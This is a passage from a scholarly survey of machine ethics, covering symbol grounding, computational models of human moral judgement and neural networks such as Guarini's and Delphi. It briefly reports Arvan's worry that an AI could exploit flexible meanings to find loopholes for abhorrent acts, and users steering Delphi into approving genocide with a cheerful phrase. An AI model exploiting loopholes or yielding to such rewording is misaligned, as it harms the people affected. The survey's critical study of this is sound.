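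The program can also extend a rule by moving up a hierarchy of categories, but only where a programmer has declared the categories compatible. In Lanzarone and Gobbo's example, a rule learned from a case with a gun covers poison only if weapons are declared compatible with the wider class of dangerous objects. This is a reasonable way to record judgements of similarity, but the programmer has to supply them, whereas McDowell thought that moral learners bring their own sense of which cases are alike. Lanzarone and Gobbo conclude, provisionally, that ethics hardly seems computable in general, but that formalising part of it may clarify the nature of the rest.

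### Connecting symbols to the world

Descriptive predicates have a problem too, because nothing in the program's rules connects *in_discomfort* with strained arms. If a programmer replaces *in_discomfort* with *p17* and *should_offer* with *q4* throughout, the program runs exactly as before. Stevan Harnad named this the symbol grounding problem in 1990 and compared it to learning Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words only in Chinese. The learner can keep looking up definitions without finding out what any of the words refers to.

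One reply is that people can supply the connection between a program's symbols and what they stand for. A shopkeeper can add up prices correctly on a pocket calculator that has no representation of what a price is. MedEthEx works in the same way, since a doctor who knows what pain is enters the scores. That is enough for a system that gives advice, but its user still has to notice what is morally relevant.

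The stronger reply is to connect the predicates to sensors. A vision model could produce *in_discomfort(woman)* from an image and pass it to the logical rules, so the symbol would depend on strained arms as well as other symbols. This seems a good answer for predicates with visible or audible signs. It is less convincing for "fully autonomous decision", which no camera can detect and which a program would have to assess by asking the patient questions. Someone who thinks that understanding discomfort requires having felt it will also say that even a reliable detector leaves *in_discomfort* without its full meaning. That objection concerns the experience claim, and a detector whose outputs match people's judgments about who is uncomfortable could still serve the verdict claim.

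### Arvan's trilemma

Even if a program can connect its terms to things in the world, someone still has to decide how much freedom it has in interpreting them. Marcus Arvan argues in *Mental Time-Travel, Semantic Flexibility, and A.I. Ethics* that every standard option fails.

If programmers fix the meanings strictly, the program will behave in rigid and inhuman ways. Kant's principle that one should treat humanity as an end, never merely as a means, could become a ban on physically damaging anyone who is not damaging someone else, which, taken literally, would forbid surgery. If programmers leave the meanings flexible, the program has to choose between interpretations on which experts disagree. Treating people as ends might require their actual consent, their possible consent, or the agreement they would give from an impartial standpoint. Arvan fears that a program could use this freedom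 to find loopholes that justify abhorrent acts. If the program instead learned the meanings from human behaviour, it would also learn from thefts and murders, and its greater abilities might magnify the faults it copied.

Arvan illustrates the first problem with a scene from the film *I, Robot*. A robot rescues a detective instead of a child from a car crash, because the child's chance of survival is slightly lower, and the detective is horrified. Arvan anticipates the objection that the robot had the wrong principle and should have given priority to children. He argues that any principle with strictly fixed meanings would produce some behaviour that most people reject, because people's own moral understanding isn't strict.

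A formalist need not fix meanings forever. A court can apply today's definition of "injury" strictly and change it after a bad result, and defeasible rules allow a program to do the same. The program is then predictable between revisions, although a revision doesn't help the first person to suffer the bad result. Programs can also learn from considered judgements instead of behaviour. MedEthEx learned from the judgements of ethicists, which exclude the murders that a record of human behaviour would include, though not necessarily the ethicists' mistakes.

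Arvan thinks machines may be able to solve this problem. In his view, people settle what moral terms mean by imagining different pasts and futures and then negotiating with one another, and he expects that machines with more processing power could do this more reliably than people. His trilemma is therefore an argument against setting meanings in advance or copying them from behaviour, and it does not rule out representing the negotiation formally.

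### Staying in touch with a language community

Seo and Thorson, in *Computation, Rule Following, and Ethics in AIs*, also think that meanings depend on other people, though they start by agreeing with the formalist. They define a rule as a procedure that relates a description of one environment to a possible state of another. A rule about paying before leaving a shop contains variables, and applying it requires working out whether a place is a shop and which items are in question. Each of these steps may involve further rules. Seo and Thorson accept the thesis that a Turing machine can compute anything computable in the physical world, and conclude that in principle a programmer can encode ethical rules.

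Knowing that someone has encoded the right rule is harder. Seo and Thorson recall that the playwright Jean Kerr, before a dinner party, forbade her sons to use the guest towels or leave their bicycles on the front steps. The boys ate the daisies on the table, which broke none of her rules. A longer list would have left out something else.

Seo and Thorson distinguish following a rule, which allows for mistakes, from merely rule-governed behaviour, such as a falling rock's. They use Wittgenstein's number series to argue that a person cannot settle privately whether she has made a mistake, because believing she was following the rule would then be the same as following it. Other people have to be able to correct her. Writing the rule as computer code doesn't remove the need for correction, because the code might contain an error and the machine might malfunction. They add that a community's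 understanding of its ethical rules changes through discussion, so a program that applied "cruel" correctly when its programmers finished it could later misapply the word without any change in its code.

They were criticizing language models such as GPT-3, which had learned from a fixed body of text and, they thought, could not take part in deliberation. The claim about deliberation is now dated, since people routinely argue with language models and correct them. But a correction in conversation does not by itself change a model's weights, so it may be lost when the conversation ends.

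The formalist can reply that contact with a community is another input. The program would then compute verdicts from both the situation and the community's latest corrections. Seo and Thorson accept something close to this, saying that nothing in their argument rules out a machine that keeps deliberating with people. Their claim is therefore that a program needs to be connected to a community, not that its part in the exchange is uncomputable.

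The reply works best where the community agrees. Mathematicians will correct anyone who writes 1,004 after 1,000, but Seo and Thorson point out that there may be no widely accepted community to consult about ethical rules. The Andersons avoid the problem by training only on dilemmas where ethicists agree and leaving the rest to people. A program that has to act on a disputed case needs a way to choose whose corrections to accept, which raises the problem Génova and colleagues described of choosing whom to survey.

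If a program did join the conversation, Seo and Thorson expect that it could reason much faster than people and that anyone could copy it cheaply, so machines might soon dominate the discussion. The use of "cruel" could then drift towards whatever was computationally efficient for them. The program would agree completely with its language community, but only because most members were now copies of the program.

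## Computational models of how people judge

The Andersons wanted a program that judges better than most people do. Cognitive scientists have also built models meant to judge the way people do, mistakes included. If such a model predicts people's verdicts on cases that its designers did not use to build it, that supports the verdict claim. The model supports the process claim only if its steps correspond to something people do to reach a verdict, which is much harder to establish.

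### Mikhail's moral grammar

The legal scholar John Mikhail took his approach from linguistics. English speakers can tell at once that "the cat sat on the mat" is a sentence and "cat the mat on sat" is not, though few can state the rules they use. Noam Chomsky explained this by supposing that speakers have an unconscious grammar. In *Universal moral grammar* (2007), Mikhail sets out a research programme to find a moral equivalent.

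A story about an accident usually doesn't mention battery or say what anyone intended, so people have to supply this themselves. Mikhail thinks that they convert the story into a structured description, roughly as follows:

1. Pick out the actions and put them in order of time.
2. Work out what causes what. "He killed the man", for example, means that he did something that caused the man to die.
3. Mark each effect as good or bad.
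4. Assume, unless the story suggests otherwise, that the agent intends the good effects and would rather avoid the bad ones.
5. Find any acts that fall under a prohibition, such as battery, which is touching someone, or causing something to touch them, without consent.

The result is a tree that starts with the agent's action. One branch leads to the goal, and side effects are on separate branches.

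Suppose a runaway trolley is heading for five men. In the switch case, a bystander can turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one man. In the footbridge case, the bystander can stop it only by pushing a large man off a bridge into its path. In both cases one man dies and five live, but most people say that the bystander may throw the switch and may not push the man. The trees differ:

```
SWITCH
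throws the switch
└ trolley turns onto the side track
   ├ trolley misses the five            GOAL
   └ trolley hits the man               side effect, battery
      └ the man dies                    side effect, homicide

FOOTBRIDGE
pushes the man                          means, battery
└ trolley hits the man                  means, battery
   ├ trolley stops before the five      GOAL
   └ the man dies                       side effect, homicide
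```

Battery and homicide are both prohibited, but the principle of double effect makes an exception when the harm is only a side effect, the good outweighs it and no better option exists. In the switch case, both prohibited acts are side effects because they lie off the branch that leads to the goal, so the exception applies. In the footbridge case, the bystander reaches the goal by means of two batteries, so it doesn't. The man's death is a side effect in both trees, since even in the footbridge case the bystander needs his body to stop the trolley but doesn't need him to die. The verdicts differ because battery is a means to the goal in the footbridge case and a side effect in the switch case.

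A program that only adds up pleasure and pain, like the Andersons' Jeremy, would give both cases the same verdict if the outcomes were equally good. Mikhail's grammar captures a difference between the cases that such a program misses. *John Mikhail on Moral Intuitions* explains that the grammar's principles should also generate every possible moral intuition mechanically and assign each one a structural description. The table of Joan's ten thousand verdicts would not meet that standard even if every verdict in it were correct.

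But people may not use these trees. Cushman (2014), in *The Psychological Origins of the Doctrine of Double Effect*, accepts that the doctrine describes a consistent feature of people's judgements and reviews several rival theories of its cause. Most of them treat the pattern as an accidental by-product of how the mind works. For instance, people might recoil more from the thought of shoving someone to his death than from the thought of flipping a switch, which would produce the same two verdicts without any tree.

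A third case can separate the two explanations. Suppose the bystander pulls a lever that opens a trapdoor under the large man. The tree for this act still has battery on the way to the goal, so the principle of double effect forbids the act, but nobody pushes the man. Joshua Greene and colleagues tested cases of this kind in 2009 and found that physical force and intention affected people's verdicts in combination, which neither explanation predicts on its own.

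### A moral outlook as a set of weights

Mikhail looks for principles that people share, but people also disagree about how much they owe to different people. Some societies regard hiring one's brother as corruption, while others regard hiring a stranger instead as deeply wrong. Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017) model this kind of disagreement in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*. They represent a moral outlook as a set of weights on other people's welfare, and ask how a child could work out the weights that the adults around them use.

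Let *Rᵢ(s)* be the welfare that person *i* gets in situation *s*, as a single number. A selfish person cares only about this number. Someone with a moral outlook has the utility

*Uᵢ(s) = (1 − γᵢ) Rᵢ(s) + γᵢ Σ αᵢⱼ Rⱼ(s)*,

where the sum runs over everyone else. The number *γᵢ*, between 0 and 1, is how much *i* cares about others in general, and *αᵢⱼ* is how much *i* values the welfare of *j* in particular.

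Nobody could learn a separate *αᵢⱼ* for every person they might meet, so in the model people calculate it from six principles. These cover oneself, kin, members of one's group, people in general, those with whom one exchanges favours, and members of a wider cooperative community. Each principle has a weight, and the weights add up to one. *αᵢⱼ* is the sum of the weights of all the principles that apply to *i* and *j*, plus a term *φᵢⱼ* for anything else that makes *i* value *j*, such as affection. *γᵢ* is one minus the weight on oneself.

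Suppose Joan puts a weight of 0.5 on herself, 0.2 on kin, 0.3 on people in general and none on the rest, so that *γ* is 0.5. Standing up would lower her welfare by 2 units and raise that of the woman with the bags by 6. If Joan stays seated, nobody's welfare changes, so the utility is 0.

| Who is standing | *α* | Utility of offering the seat |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger | 0.3 | 0.5 × (−2) + 0.5 × 0.3 × 6 = −0.1 |
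| Joan's sister | 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5 | 0.5 × (−2) + 0.5 × 0.5 × 6 = 0.5 |

So Joan should offer the seat to her sister but, by a small margin, not to a stranger. The model allows for mistakes, in which people choose the option with the lower utility. The probability of choosing an option grows with *e^(βU)*, where a larger *β* means fewer mistakes. If *β* is 2, Joan offers her seat to the stranger 45% of the time and to her sister 73% of the time.

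Because choices depend on weights, someone who watches Joan can infer her weights using Bayes' rule. Suppose a child thinks Joan is equally likely to have the outlook above or to be clannish, with a weight of 0.5 on herself, 0.5 on kin and nothing on anybody else. A clannish Joan would offer her seat to a stranger only about 12% of the time. If the child sees Joan give up her seat to a stranger once, the probability that she has the first outlook rises from 50% to 79%, and after a second time it rises to 93%. Watching Joan with her sister wouldn't help the child tell the two outlooks apart, because both give a sister an *α* of 0.5 and so predict the same behaviour.

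Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues make the learning hierarchical. The learner also assumes that members of a group have similar weights, and it estimates the group's average. After watching some members, it can roughly predict what a new one will do. In the simulations, a learner in a society of 20 agents, divided into two groups, sees mostly the choices of its own relatives and group. It soon estimates these agents' outlooks well but remains very uncertain about the other group. It is also slow to discover which pairs of agents exchange favours.

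These simulations show that the problem can be solved, but not that children solve it this way. The simulated learner sees 500, 1,000 or 2,000 choices, so "a few observed judgements" means a few for each relationship, not a few in total. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) later applied a related model to people's judgements about what autonomous vehicles should do.

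Knowing other people's weights doesn't determine one's own, so Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues add two motives. Learners move their weights towards those of the people they value, and they adjust them to fit their own attachments. If a man who cares little about foreigners comes to love one, the *φ* for that person is high and his principles don't explain it. He can remove the inconsistency by raising the weight on people in general, which makes every other foreigner matter more to him too. This is an attractive explanation of how moral views can change within a generation, which copying one's elders could not produce. However, the model takes the affection as given, in the form of a number.

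The formula also omits factors that other work in the literature treats as central. It depends only on who ends up with how much welfare, so it cannot distinguish the switch case from the footbridge case when everyone involved is a stranger to the bystander. And since no *α* is below zero, a bully's enjoyment counts slightly in favour of bullying, whereas Dancy would say that it should count against it.

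### When people think a rule may be broken

Most of everyday moral life involves rules such as "wait your turn", which the weights don't represent. People follow these rules and also know when to ignore them. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) studied this with queues in *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* They recruited 407 people online and analysed the answers of the 301 who passed an attention check. Each participant read scenarios set in one place, which was a deli (12 scenarios), a bathroom (7) or airport security (6), and said whether it was acceptable for someone to go to the front.

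At the deli, the person who wants to jump the queue has dropped his soup spoon and needs another, is diabetic and urgently needs sugar, or just wants to order a sandwich. At the airport, the person's flight leaves in either twenty minutes or three hours. Participants also rated, on a scale from −50 to +50, how much better or worse off the queue-jumper would be, as well as the first, middle and last person in line and everyone in the line combined. They also judged how things would go for people if everyone in that situation jumped the queue, and how likely the situation was on any given day.

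People disagreed about many of the scenarios, so the proportion who accepted queue-jumping varied gradually from one scenario to another. Awad and colleagues take this as a first hint that participants were not using a simple rule, such as "you may go ahead if you don't want the main service". They are probably right that no single rule explains the results, but the proportion could also vary gradually if each person used a simple rule and those rules differed. Awad and colleagues themselves note that some people might count anything a cashier does as the deli's main service, while others might count only sales.

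People were less likely to accept queue-jumping when they reported worse consequences. Their answers to the question about everyone doing it were most strongly related to their verdicts. The benefit to the queue-jumper had no detectable influence in the later tests, which suggests that people were thinking about the harm to others. Participants also judged queue-jumping at the airport differently from queue-jumping at the deli or the bathroom.

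Universalization means asking "what if everyone did that?", and it is easy to express as a calculation. The steps are to estimate how many people would want to do the same thing, work out the consequences if they all did, and convert the result into a degree of acceptability. Suppose customers skip the queue to replace a dropped spoon or buy a soda, and each request takes ten seconds. If two customers a day drop a spoon, they delay the queue by 20 seconds in total, but if sixty want a soda, they delay it by ten minutes. This explains why people can judge equal delays differently. It doesn't explain why a customer may usually ask for tap water without queuing, unless far fewer people want water than soda.

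To encode their results, Awad and colleagues started from conditional preference networks, or CP-nets, which record preferences that depend on circumstances, such as "red wine rather than white if there is meat". In their example, John never lets anyone go ahead of him at an airport. Elsewhere he lets people ahead if he is on time but not if he is late. A CP-net stores this as a small table:

| Where is John? | Is he on time? | He prefers |
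|---|---|---|
| Airport | Yes or no | Not to let the person ahead |
| Elsewhere | Yes | To let the person ahead |
| Elsewhere | No | Not to let the person ahead |

An ordinary CP-net contains only variables that someone can have preferences about. John is at an airport, but he has no preference about that. Awad and colleagues therefore extended the formalism to SEP-nets (scenario, evaluation and preference). Scenario variables hold the place and the reason for jumping the queue. Evaluation variables depend on the scenario and hold estimates, such as how much worse off the last person will be. The verdict can depend on the evaluations or directly on the scenario.

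The two routes to the verdict correspond to the two kinds of thinking in dual-process theories, quick judgment by rules and slower reasoning. The network represents a quick rule if "airport" leads straight to "no", and slower reasoning if the program first estimates the harm to people in the queue or what would happen if everyone cut in line. Psychologists had mostly connected slow moral reasoning with adding up outcomes. Awad and colleagues also include thinking about what people could agree to.

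The network summarizes the data well, but the evidence that people take these two routes is thin. Half the participants gave their ratings before their verdicts and half afterwards, and the order made no significant difference in any scenario. Awad and colleagues conjecture that people had already made the evaluations to reach a verdict. People may equally have decided first and then rated the consequences of whatever they disapproved of as worse. The network also has entries only for the 25 reasons. A customer who drops a fork is not among them, so someone would have to supply estimates for that case before the program could produce a verdict.

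### Bargaining in the head

Contractualism is a family of moral theories that base right and wrong on what people could agree to. *Resource-rational contractualism* (Levine, Chater and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a theory of how people make moral judgments. Ideally, everyone affected by a decision would negotiate about it under fair conditions. That would usually take too long, so people use easier methods that usually give a similar answer. They may imagine the negotiation (called virtual bargaining), add up consequences, or follow a rule. The term "resource-rational" refers to the proposal that people choose among these methods by weighing accuracy against effort.

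Taking coffee from a colleague's desk breaks the rule against stealing. But the colleague may well run out one day too, and would probably agree that each can take some of the other's. Someone who imagines this agreement will conclude that taking the coffee is fine.

Suppose the rule matches the outcome of real negotiation 80% of the time, and an imagined bargain matches it 95% of the time but takes 3 units of effort. If a mistake is as bad as spending *S* units of effort, imagining the bargain saves *0.15 × S* units on average, so it is worth the effort only when *S* is above 20. The theory therefore predicts that people will rely on rules when little is at stake and bargain in their heads when a lot is.

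Wu, Ren and colleagues (2023), in *Resource rational moral judgment*, tested this by changing the stakes in two dilemmas. As the stakes rose, more people used the effortful method instead of a general rule. The evidence for the same pattern in large language models was mixed. The result in people is better evidence about process than a correlation between ratings and verdicts, because the experimenters changed the stakes and the theory had predicted the effect. Trujillo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Resource-Rational Virtual Bargaining for Moral Judgment*, have since developed the idea into a probabilistic model. Such a model gives each verdict a probability, which researchers can compare with the share of people who reach it.

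Others want machines to use the theory. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) argues for this in general. *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) formalises virtual bargaining as an exchange of reasons, but it is meant for artificial agents and doesn't try to fit human data. Contractualism can also work without bargaining. In *Bounded Morality* (2026), a contractualist program judges a course of events by how the worst-off person fares.

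*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published 27 commentaries on Levine and colleagues' article in June 2026. Lloyd, in *Animals, future generations, and resource-rational contractualism*, objects that the theory cannot easily explain people's moral judgements about animals and future generations, because neither can bargain. Lloyd also thinks that theories based on rules or consequences explain more than Levine and colleagues allow. *The challenge of moral hierarchy in resource-rational contractualism* argues that computing capacity alone does not determine which method people use. It points to people's preferences among kinds of judgement, and to the persistence of decisions made without a model of the consequences.

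*What is Morality for?*, by Lieder, Cheung and Maier, raises what seems to be the most serious difficulty. The ideal that people approximate may be the best consequences for everyone, and they may follow rules and imagine agreements because these ways of approximating it take less effort. This theory and resource-rational contractualism both predict that people use rules when the stakes are low and think more carefully when they are high, so Wu and colleagues' result cannot decide between them. Only cases where an ideal negotiation would not lead to the best total outcome could do so, such as one where a small group loses badly so that many others gain a little. In *Agreements and disagreements with resource-rational contractualism*, Levine, Chater and colleagues treat the commentaries as help in revising the theory and clarifying its limits.

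### Adjusting principles and judgements together

A model of how people judge doesn't establish how they should judge. In *Computational ethics* (2022), Awad, Levine and eighteen co-authors, including the Andersons and Mikhail, propose a way to get from one to the other. They follow the example of Marr's work on vision, because describing vision as a computation helped both to explain human sight and to build machines that can see. They hope that a computational description of ethics will do the same for moral judgement.

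Their method is a version of reflective equilibrium, which John Rawls made famous. A person compares general principles with judgements about particular cases and, where they conflict, revises one or the other until they agree. In the computational version, the principles are formulas or code, and the judgements are statistics from representative samples of experts and the public. Researchers alternate between formalising principles and evaluating them on test cases.

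For example, a program that allocates donated kidneys could maximise the number of transplants, but many allocations achieve that maximum while giving the kidneys to different people. Suppose the designers break ties in favour of patients in better general health. In the evaluation stage, they find that this disadvantages poorer patients, because poverty has already made them ill in other ways. The designers realise that they had cared about this all along without saying so, add it to the principle and test again.

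Reflective equilibrium works well when one side of a conflict is obviously mistaken, but it is less helpful when both sides are confident. For example, a German commission on autonomous vehicles, set up in 2016, ruled out using age to decide whom to save, while surveys found that the public would typically spare the young over the old. Reflective equilibrium requires somebody to give way but doesn't specify who. Awad and colleagues treat that choice as a topic for research, and suggest that one could use what the public would think without ignorance, confusion or bias. For kidney allocation, researchers would ask people which features of patients matter, learn the weights from their choices between pairs of patients, and then correct the weights using evidence about what unbiased people would choose, which requires someone to decide what counts as bias.

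### What a good fit shows

Even a model that predicted people's verdicts almost perfectly would cover only how they judge a situation after its relevant features have been noticed. Participants in the queue study read that a man had dropped his spoon, so they didn't have to notice it themselves. The comparison between the model and the participants is still fair, because both start from the same description. In the weights model, the learner is given welfare as a number and told who is related to whom. Mikhail's model starts from less processed input than the others, since its conversion rules have to extract causes and intentions from a story, but the story's writer has already left out irrelevant details such as the colour of the trolley.

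The experimenters also choose which features the model can use, so the model does not have to solve the relevance problem. Awad and colleagues asked about welfare, likelihood and what would happen if everyone did the same, but not about whether the queue-jumper was polite. If politeness affects people's verdicts, the network can represent that effect only through a variable that happens to correlate with politeness.

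Different processes can also produce the same verdicts, as Joan's two possible outlooks did when the passenger was her sister. A case on which the candidate models disagree, like the stranger or the trapdoor, can help tell them apart, and so can a change in the conditions, like raising the stakes. More cases on which the models agree don't help. Even evidence that separates the models favours one only over the rivals that somebody has thought of.

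People's own accounts of how they reached a moral verdict may be unreliable. The best-known reason to think so is moral dumbfounding, in which people hold firmly to a verdict they cannot support. In an experiment that Jonathan Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy described in 2000, participants read about a brother and sister, Julie and Mark, who sleep together once while travelling. They use two kinds of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most participants said this was wrong and mentioned dangers such as birth defects or emotional harm. When the interviewer pointed out that the story excluded these, many dropped the reasons but kept the verdict, and some said they just knew it was wrong.

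Haidt concluded that intuition usually produces the verdict and that people look for reasons afterwards. Edward Royzman and colleagues challenged this in 2015. They found that many participants did not believe the story's assurance that no harm would come of it, and that few were left without a reason once this was taken into account. This is a strong reply, because it is sensible to doubt such an assurance and "it could have gone badly" is a good reason. It shows that dumbfounding may be much rarer than Haidt thought, but not that the reasons people give produced their verdicts.

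Because of this uncertainty, asking for explanations is a limited way to test a model of moral judgement. Moor wanted to test a machine by asking it to justify its decisions, but a person with a firm and perhaps correct verdict might fail that test. Mikhail's theory predicts that people will often be unable to state the principles they use, so their failure to do so is not evidence against it. It is also not much evidence for the theory if someone judges the two trolley cases, hears a researcher explain the principle of double effect, and says that this is exactly what he had in mind.

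## Learning moral judgement from examples

Someone who is certain that Julie and Mark did wrong, but cannot say why, has a verdict without a principle. A neural network that has learned to sort moral cases is normally in the same position. Its designers give it cases together with people's verdicts, rather than the doctrine of double effect or a formula with a place for each person's welfare. A training procedure then adjusts the numbers inside the network until its outputs agree with those verdicts.

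Dancy suggested that such networks might answer Jackson, Pettit and Smith's argument from learning by showing how someone can judge new cases without relying on principles. A network follows rules, such as the one for adjusting its weights, but none of them is about right and wrong.

### From labelled cases to a space of cases

The first step is to turn a case into numbers. In the simplest scheme, each feature has a slot *xᵢ* that is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it isn't. The network multiplies each slot by a weight *wᵢ* and adds up the results to get an output *y*. Let 1 mean permissible and −1 impermissible, and let *t* be the verdict a person has given. After each case, the training procedure changes every weight by

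*Δwᵢ = −η (y − t) xᵢ*,

where *η* is a small number that sets the size of the steps. Suppose Jack kills Jill to make money, so that two features are present, and the output is 0.2 although the label is −1. If *η* is 0.1, both weights fall by 0.1 × 1.2 = 0.12, and the same case now gets −0.04. Going through all the cases many times brings the outputs close to the labels, provided that some set of weights can do so.

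No set of weights connecting the inputs directly to the output gives the right answer in every case of Dancy's example of coloured objects and the drug. Adding a layer of hidden units between the inputs and the output solves this. Each hidden unit computes its own weighted sum of the inputs and applies a nonlinear function to it, and the output unit combines the results. One hidden unit might come to respond when an object looks red to a sober person and another when it looks blue to a drugged one, and the output could be "red" whenever either is active. The units develop these responses in training, without anyone specifying them, as a procedure called backpropagation carries the error back through the layers and adjusts all the weights.

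A network with 24 hidden units turns each case into 24 numbers, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point. The output depends only on where that point lies, so cases with the same verdict tend to lie in the same region, and a new case gets the verdict of the region it falls into. In *Rules*, Paul Churchland explores models of this kind as an account of how brains store moral knowledge. He argues that no living creature could pick out the relevant rule from a huge stock and apply it in real time.

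On one version of this view, people recognise a situation by matching it to a learned prototype, and a misunderstanding ends with a "click" when new information shifts the brain's activity to a different prototype. Murdoch's example of M is hard to explain on this account, because M came to see D differently without learning anything new about her.

### Jack, Jill and the imposed burden

Guarini trained neural networks to classify actions involving two people, Jack and Jill, as morally permissible or impermissible. *Artificial Moral Agents (AMAs)* (Wallach, 2007) describes the first network, which learned from 22 cases, such as Jack killing Jill and saving innocent lives (permissible), or killing her and making a lot of money (impermissible). Guarini then tested it on 38 more cases. It classified them fairly well, but it could acquire a bias for or against one sex unless the training set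 included exactly matching cases for Jack and Jill.

A person can often catch such a mistake by using contrast cases, which differ in only one feature. If the verdicts differ and that feature can't justify the difference, one of the verdicts has to change. Guarini considered this method for revising classifications, but the network could not reclassify cases, derive a principle or give a rationale. Someone would have to notice the mismatch, correct a label and train the network again. According to Wallach, Guarini thought that a fuller artificial moral agent would need to do this itself.

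His later network is recurrent, which means that it reads a case one phrase at a time and keeps a record of what it has read. It has 8 input units, 24 hidden units, 24 context units and one output unit. In simplified form, the hidden values after phrase *k* are

*hₖ = f(W xₖ + U hₖ₋₁)*,

where *xₖ* is an eight-number code for the phrase, *W* and *U* are tables of weights, and the context units hold the previous hidden values *hₖ₋₁*. The phrases cover the two people, two acts (killing and allowing to die), six motives and eight consequences. Guarini found that training worked far better if the network received verdicts on the case as it built up, rather than only at the end. Some networks that could not learn the other way learned like this.

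He trained it on 59 cases and tested it on 267. The most interesting ones come from Judith Jarvis Thomson's article on abortion. You wake up connected to a famous violinist, who will die unless your kidneys filter his blood for nine months. Thomson argued that if you may disconnect yourself, a woman pregnant through rape may end the pregnancy, since in both cases somebody has forcibly made one life dependent on another. Some reply that disconnecting the violinist only allows him to die, whereas abortion kills. Guarini chose labels that fit this reply:

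| Case | Training cases | Test cases | Network's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allows someone to die, and is freed from an imposed burden | 4 | 33 | Permissible every time |
| Kills someone, and is freed from an imposed burden | 4 | 33 | Impermissible every time |

He wanted to know whether a network could represent the two cases as similar even when it gave them opposite verdicts. A person has to see them as similar before Thomson's comparison can change their mind. He wasn't trying to settle the question of abortion.

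Nobody can picture 24 dimensions, so he rotated the space to find the directions along which the cases varied most. The first of these separated permissible cases from impermissible ones. He measured closeness by Mahalanobis distance, which is how far a point is from the centre of a cluster relative to the cluster's spread. For example, a point 4 units from the centre of a cluster with a spread of 4 is at distance 1, while a point 3 units from the centre of a cluster with a spread of 1 is at distance 3. By this measure, a case of killing to escape an imposed burden was closer to the permissible cases, although the network had classified it as impermissible.

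Guarini did not tell the network which cases were alike. He points out that people don't give children detailed lessons in similarity either, and that a sense of it may be a by-product of learning to classify. A program might therefore get its sense of "going on in the same way" from learning to classify cases. But he concedes that he knows of no research on how people judge the similarity of moral situations that would support this measure of similarity over another.

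### Does the network contain principles?

Guarini explains the odd case by saying that, in this network, killing counts against an act and escaping an imposed burden counts in its favour. He never directly trained the network on bare cases such as "Jack kills Jill", but it classified them as impermissible. When he replaced the verb with a code the network had not been trained on, so that Jill did something unspecified to Jack and was freed from a burden, it classified the case as permissible. Adding killing, revenge or the suffering of many innocents to a case reliably moved it towards the impermissible end of the space. Adding self-defence or the relief of extreme suffering moved it the other way.

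He thinks the escape from the burden outweighs the killing in the weights leading to the hidden units, which puts the case near the permissible ones. In the weights leading to the output, the killing outweighs the escape. The two features change in strength but not in direction.

He calls such a generalisation a contributory standard. It fixes whether a feature counts for or against an act, but not how much, and other features can amplify or weaken its effect. For instance, planning makes a bank robber's killings worse. But when an army fighting in self-defence plans carefully how to kill within the laws of war, the planning may make its killings less bad, because it keeps them from getting out of hand.

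If Guarini is right, networks support Dancy's view less than he hoped. Suppose killing had no tendency to count for or against an act outside a particular combination of features. Then nothing the network learned from its 59 cases would bear on the other 267, and it would have to store a separate verdict for each. Dancy avoids this problem by allowing features to count one way by default, with context able to reverse it.

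Guarini answers with three versions of a story in which a large man is stuck in the mouth of a cave and many people are trapped behind him. They can save themselves by killing him, gravely wounding him, or asking him to exert himself a little. Even someone who accepts all three will find the killing much more like the wounding than like the request. But if saving lives cancelled the wrongness of killing, nothing would count against either the killing or the request, and the two should seem alike.

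The cave example shows that killing can still count against an act that is permissible overall, but not that every moral feature behaves this way. Guarini's network is limited as evidence in a similar way, because he chose the labels. A network with hidden units can learn the drug example, in which something's looking red can be a reason for or against believing it is red. If his cases had included a feature that worked like this, the trained network would presumably have represented that too. His experiment shows that a network trained without principles can still learn something that principles describe, but it can't show that morality consists of such principles. *Artificial Moral Cognition* presents a model that combines neural networks with simulated evolution and is meant to illustrate moral particularism, so people who build networks disagree about this too.

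Contributory standards also have to be short enough to reason with, or "surveyable", in Guarini's (2010) term from *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*. As with moral codes, a program can still use a standard that is too long for people to use.

Guarini (2013), in *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences*, concludes that reasons structure the network's space only implicitly. The network cannot represent these reasons explicitly or output them. He suggests that a second process could read the space and use it to construct arguments from one case to another.

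### Delphi

Eight-number codes for "kills" and "in self-defence" leave out nearly everything a person would say about a moral situation. By 2021, researchers could train networks on ordinary sentences instead. The best-known result was Delphi, a system from the Allen Institute for AI that Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* Its developers took a language model, a network trained to predict text, and trained it further on about 1.7 million examples of people's moral judgements. When they released Delphi, they reported that human reviewers accepted up to 92.1% of its answers, compared with 52.3% for GPT-3, a general language model without this training.

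Delphi's answers depended to some extent on circumstances. It labelled killing a bear wrong, killing one to please your child bad, and killing one to save your child okay. But it labelled exploding a nuclear bomb wrong, even to save your child. These answers did not come from a list of rules about bears and bombs.

Small changes in wording could also mislead Delphi. Users found that adding a cheerful phrase such as "if it makes everybody happy" could make it approve of genocide, which it otherwise condemned. It ranked stabbing someone "with" a cheeseburger as more acceptable than stabbing someone "over" a cheeseburger, though the first phrase might only mean that the victim was holding one. Jiang and colleagues described Delphi as imperfect and proposed using it as a component in other systems.

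Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* that the task itself is the problem. They begin with the data, which came from five existing collections. Three of these relied largely or entirely on a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Paid online workers supplied the judgements, and most were white Americans in the collections that recorded who they were.

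Many of the judgements weren't moral ones, either. Delphi's answers included health advice, such as that it is bad to drink soy milk if you are allergic to soy. They also included advice against drinking coffee for Mormons, apparently on religious grounds, and for pregnant women, apparently on medical ones.

Talat and colleagues write the presumed aim of the training as minimising

*−Σ log p(jₙ | sₙ)*,

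where *sₙ* is the description of a situation, *jₙ* the judgement an annotator gave, and *p* the probability the model assigns to that judgement. The model does best when *p* matches the proportions among the annotators. If 60% of them call something wrong and 40% call it fine, the ideal model assigns 0.6 and 0.4. A system that prints only the likelier answer then hides the disagreement. Even a perfect model could at most reproduce what one population thought at one time.

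Majority answers can also contradict one another when no individual does. Suppose three people judge whether Joan must keep her seat for a friend:

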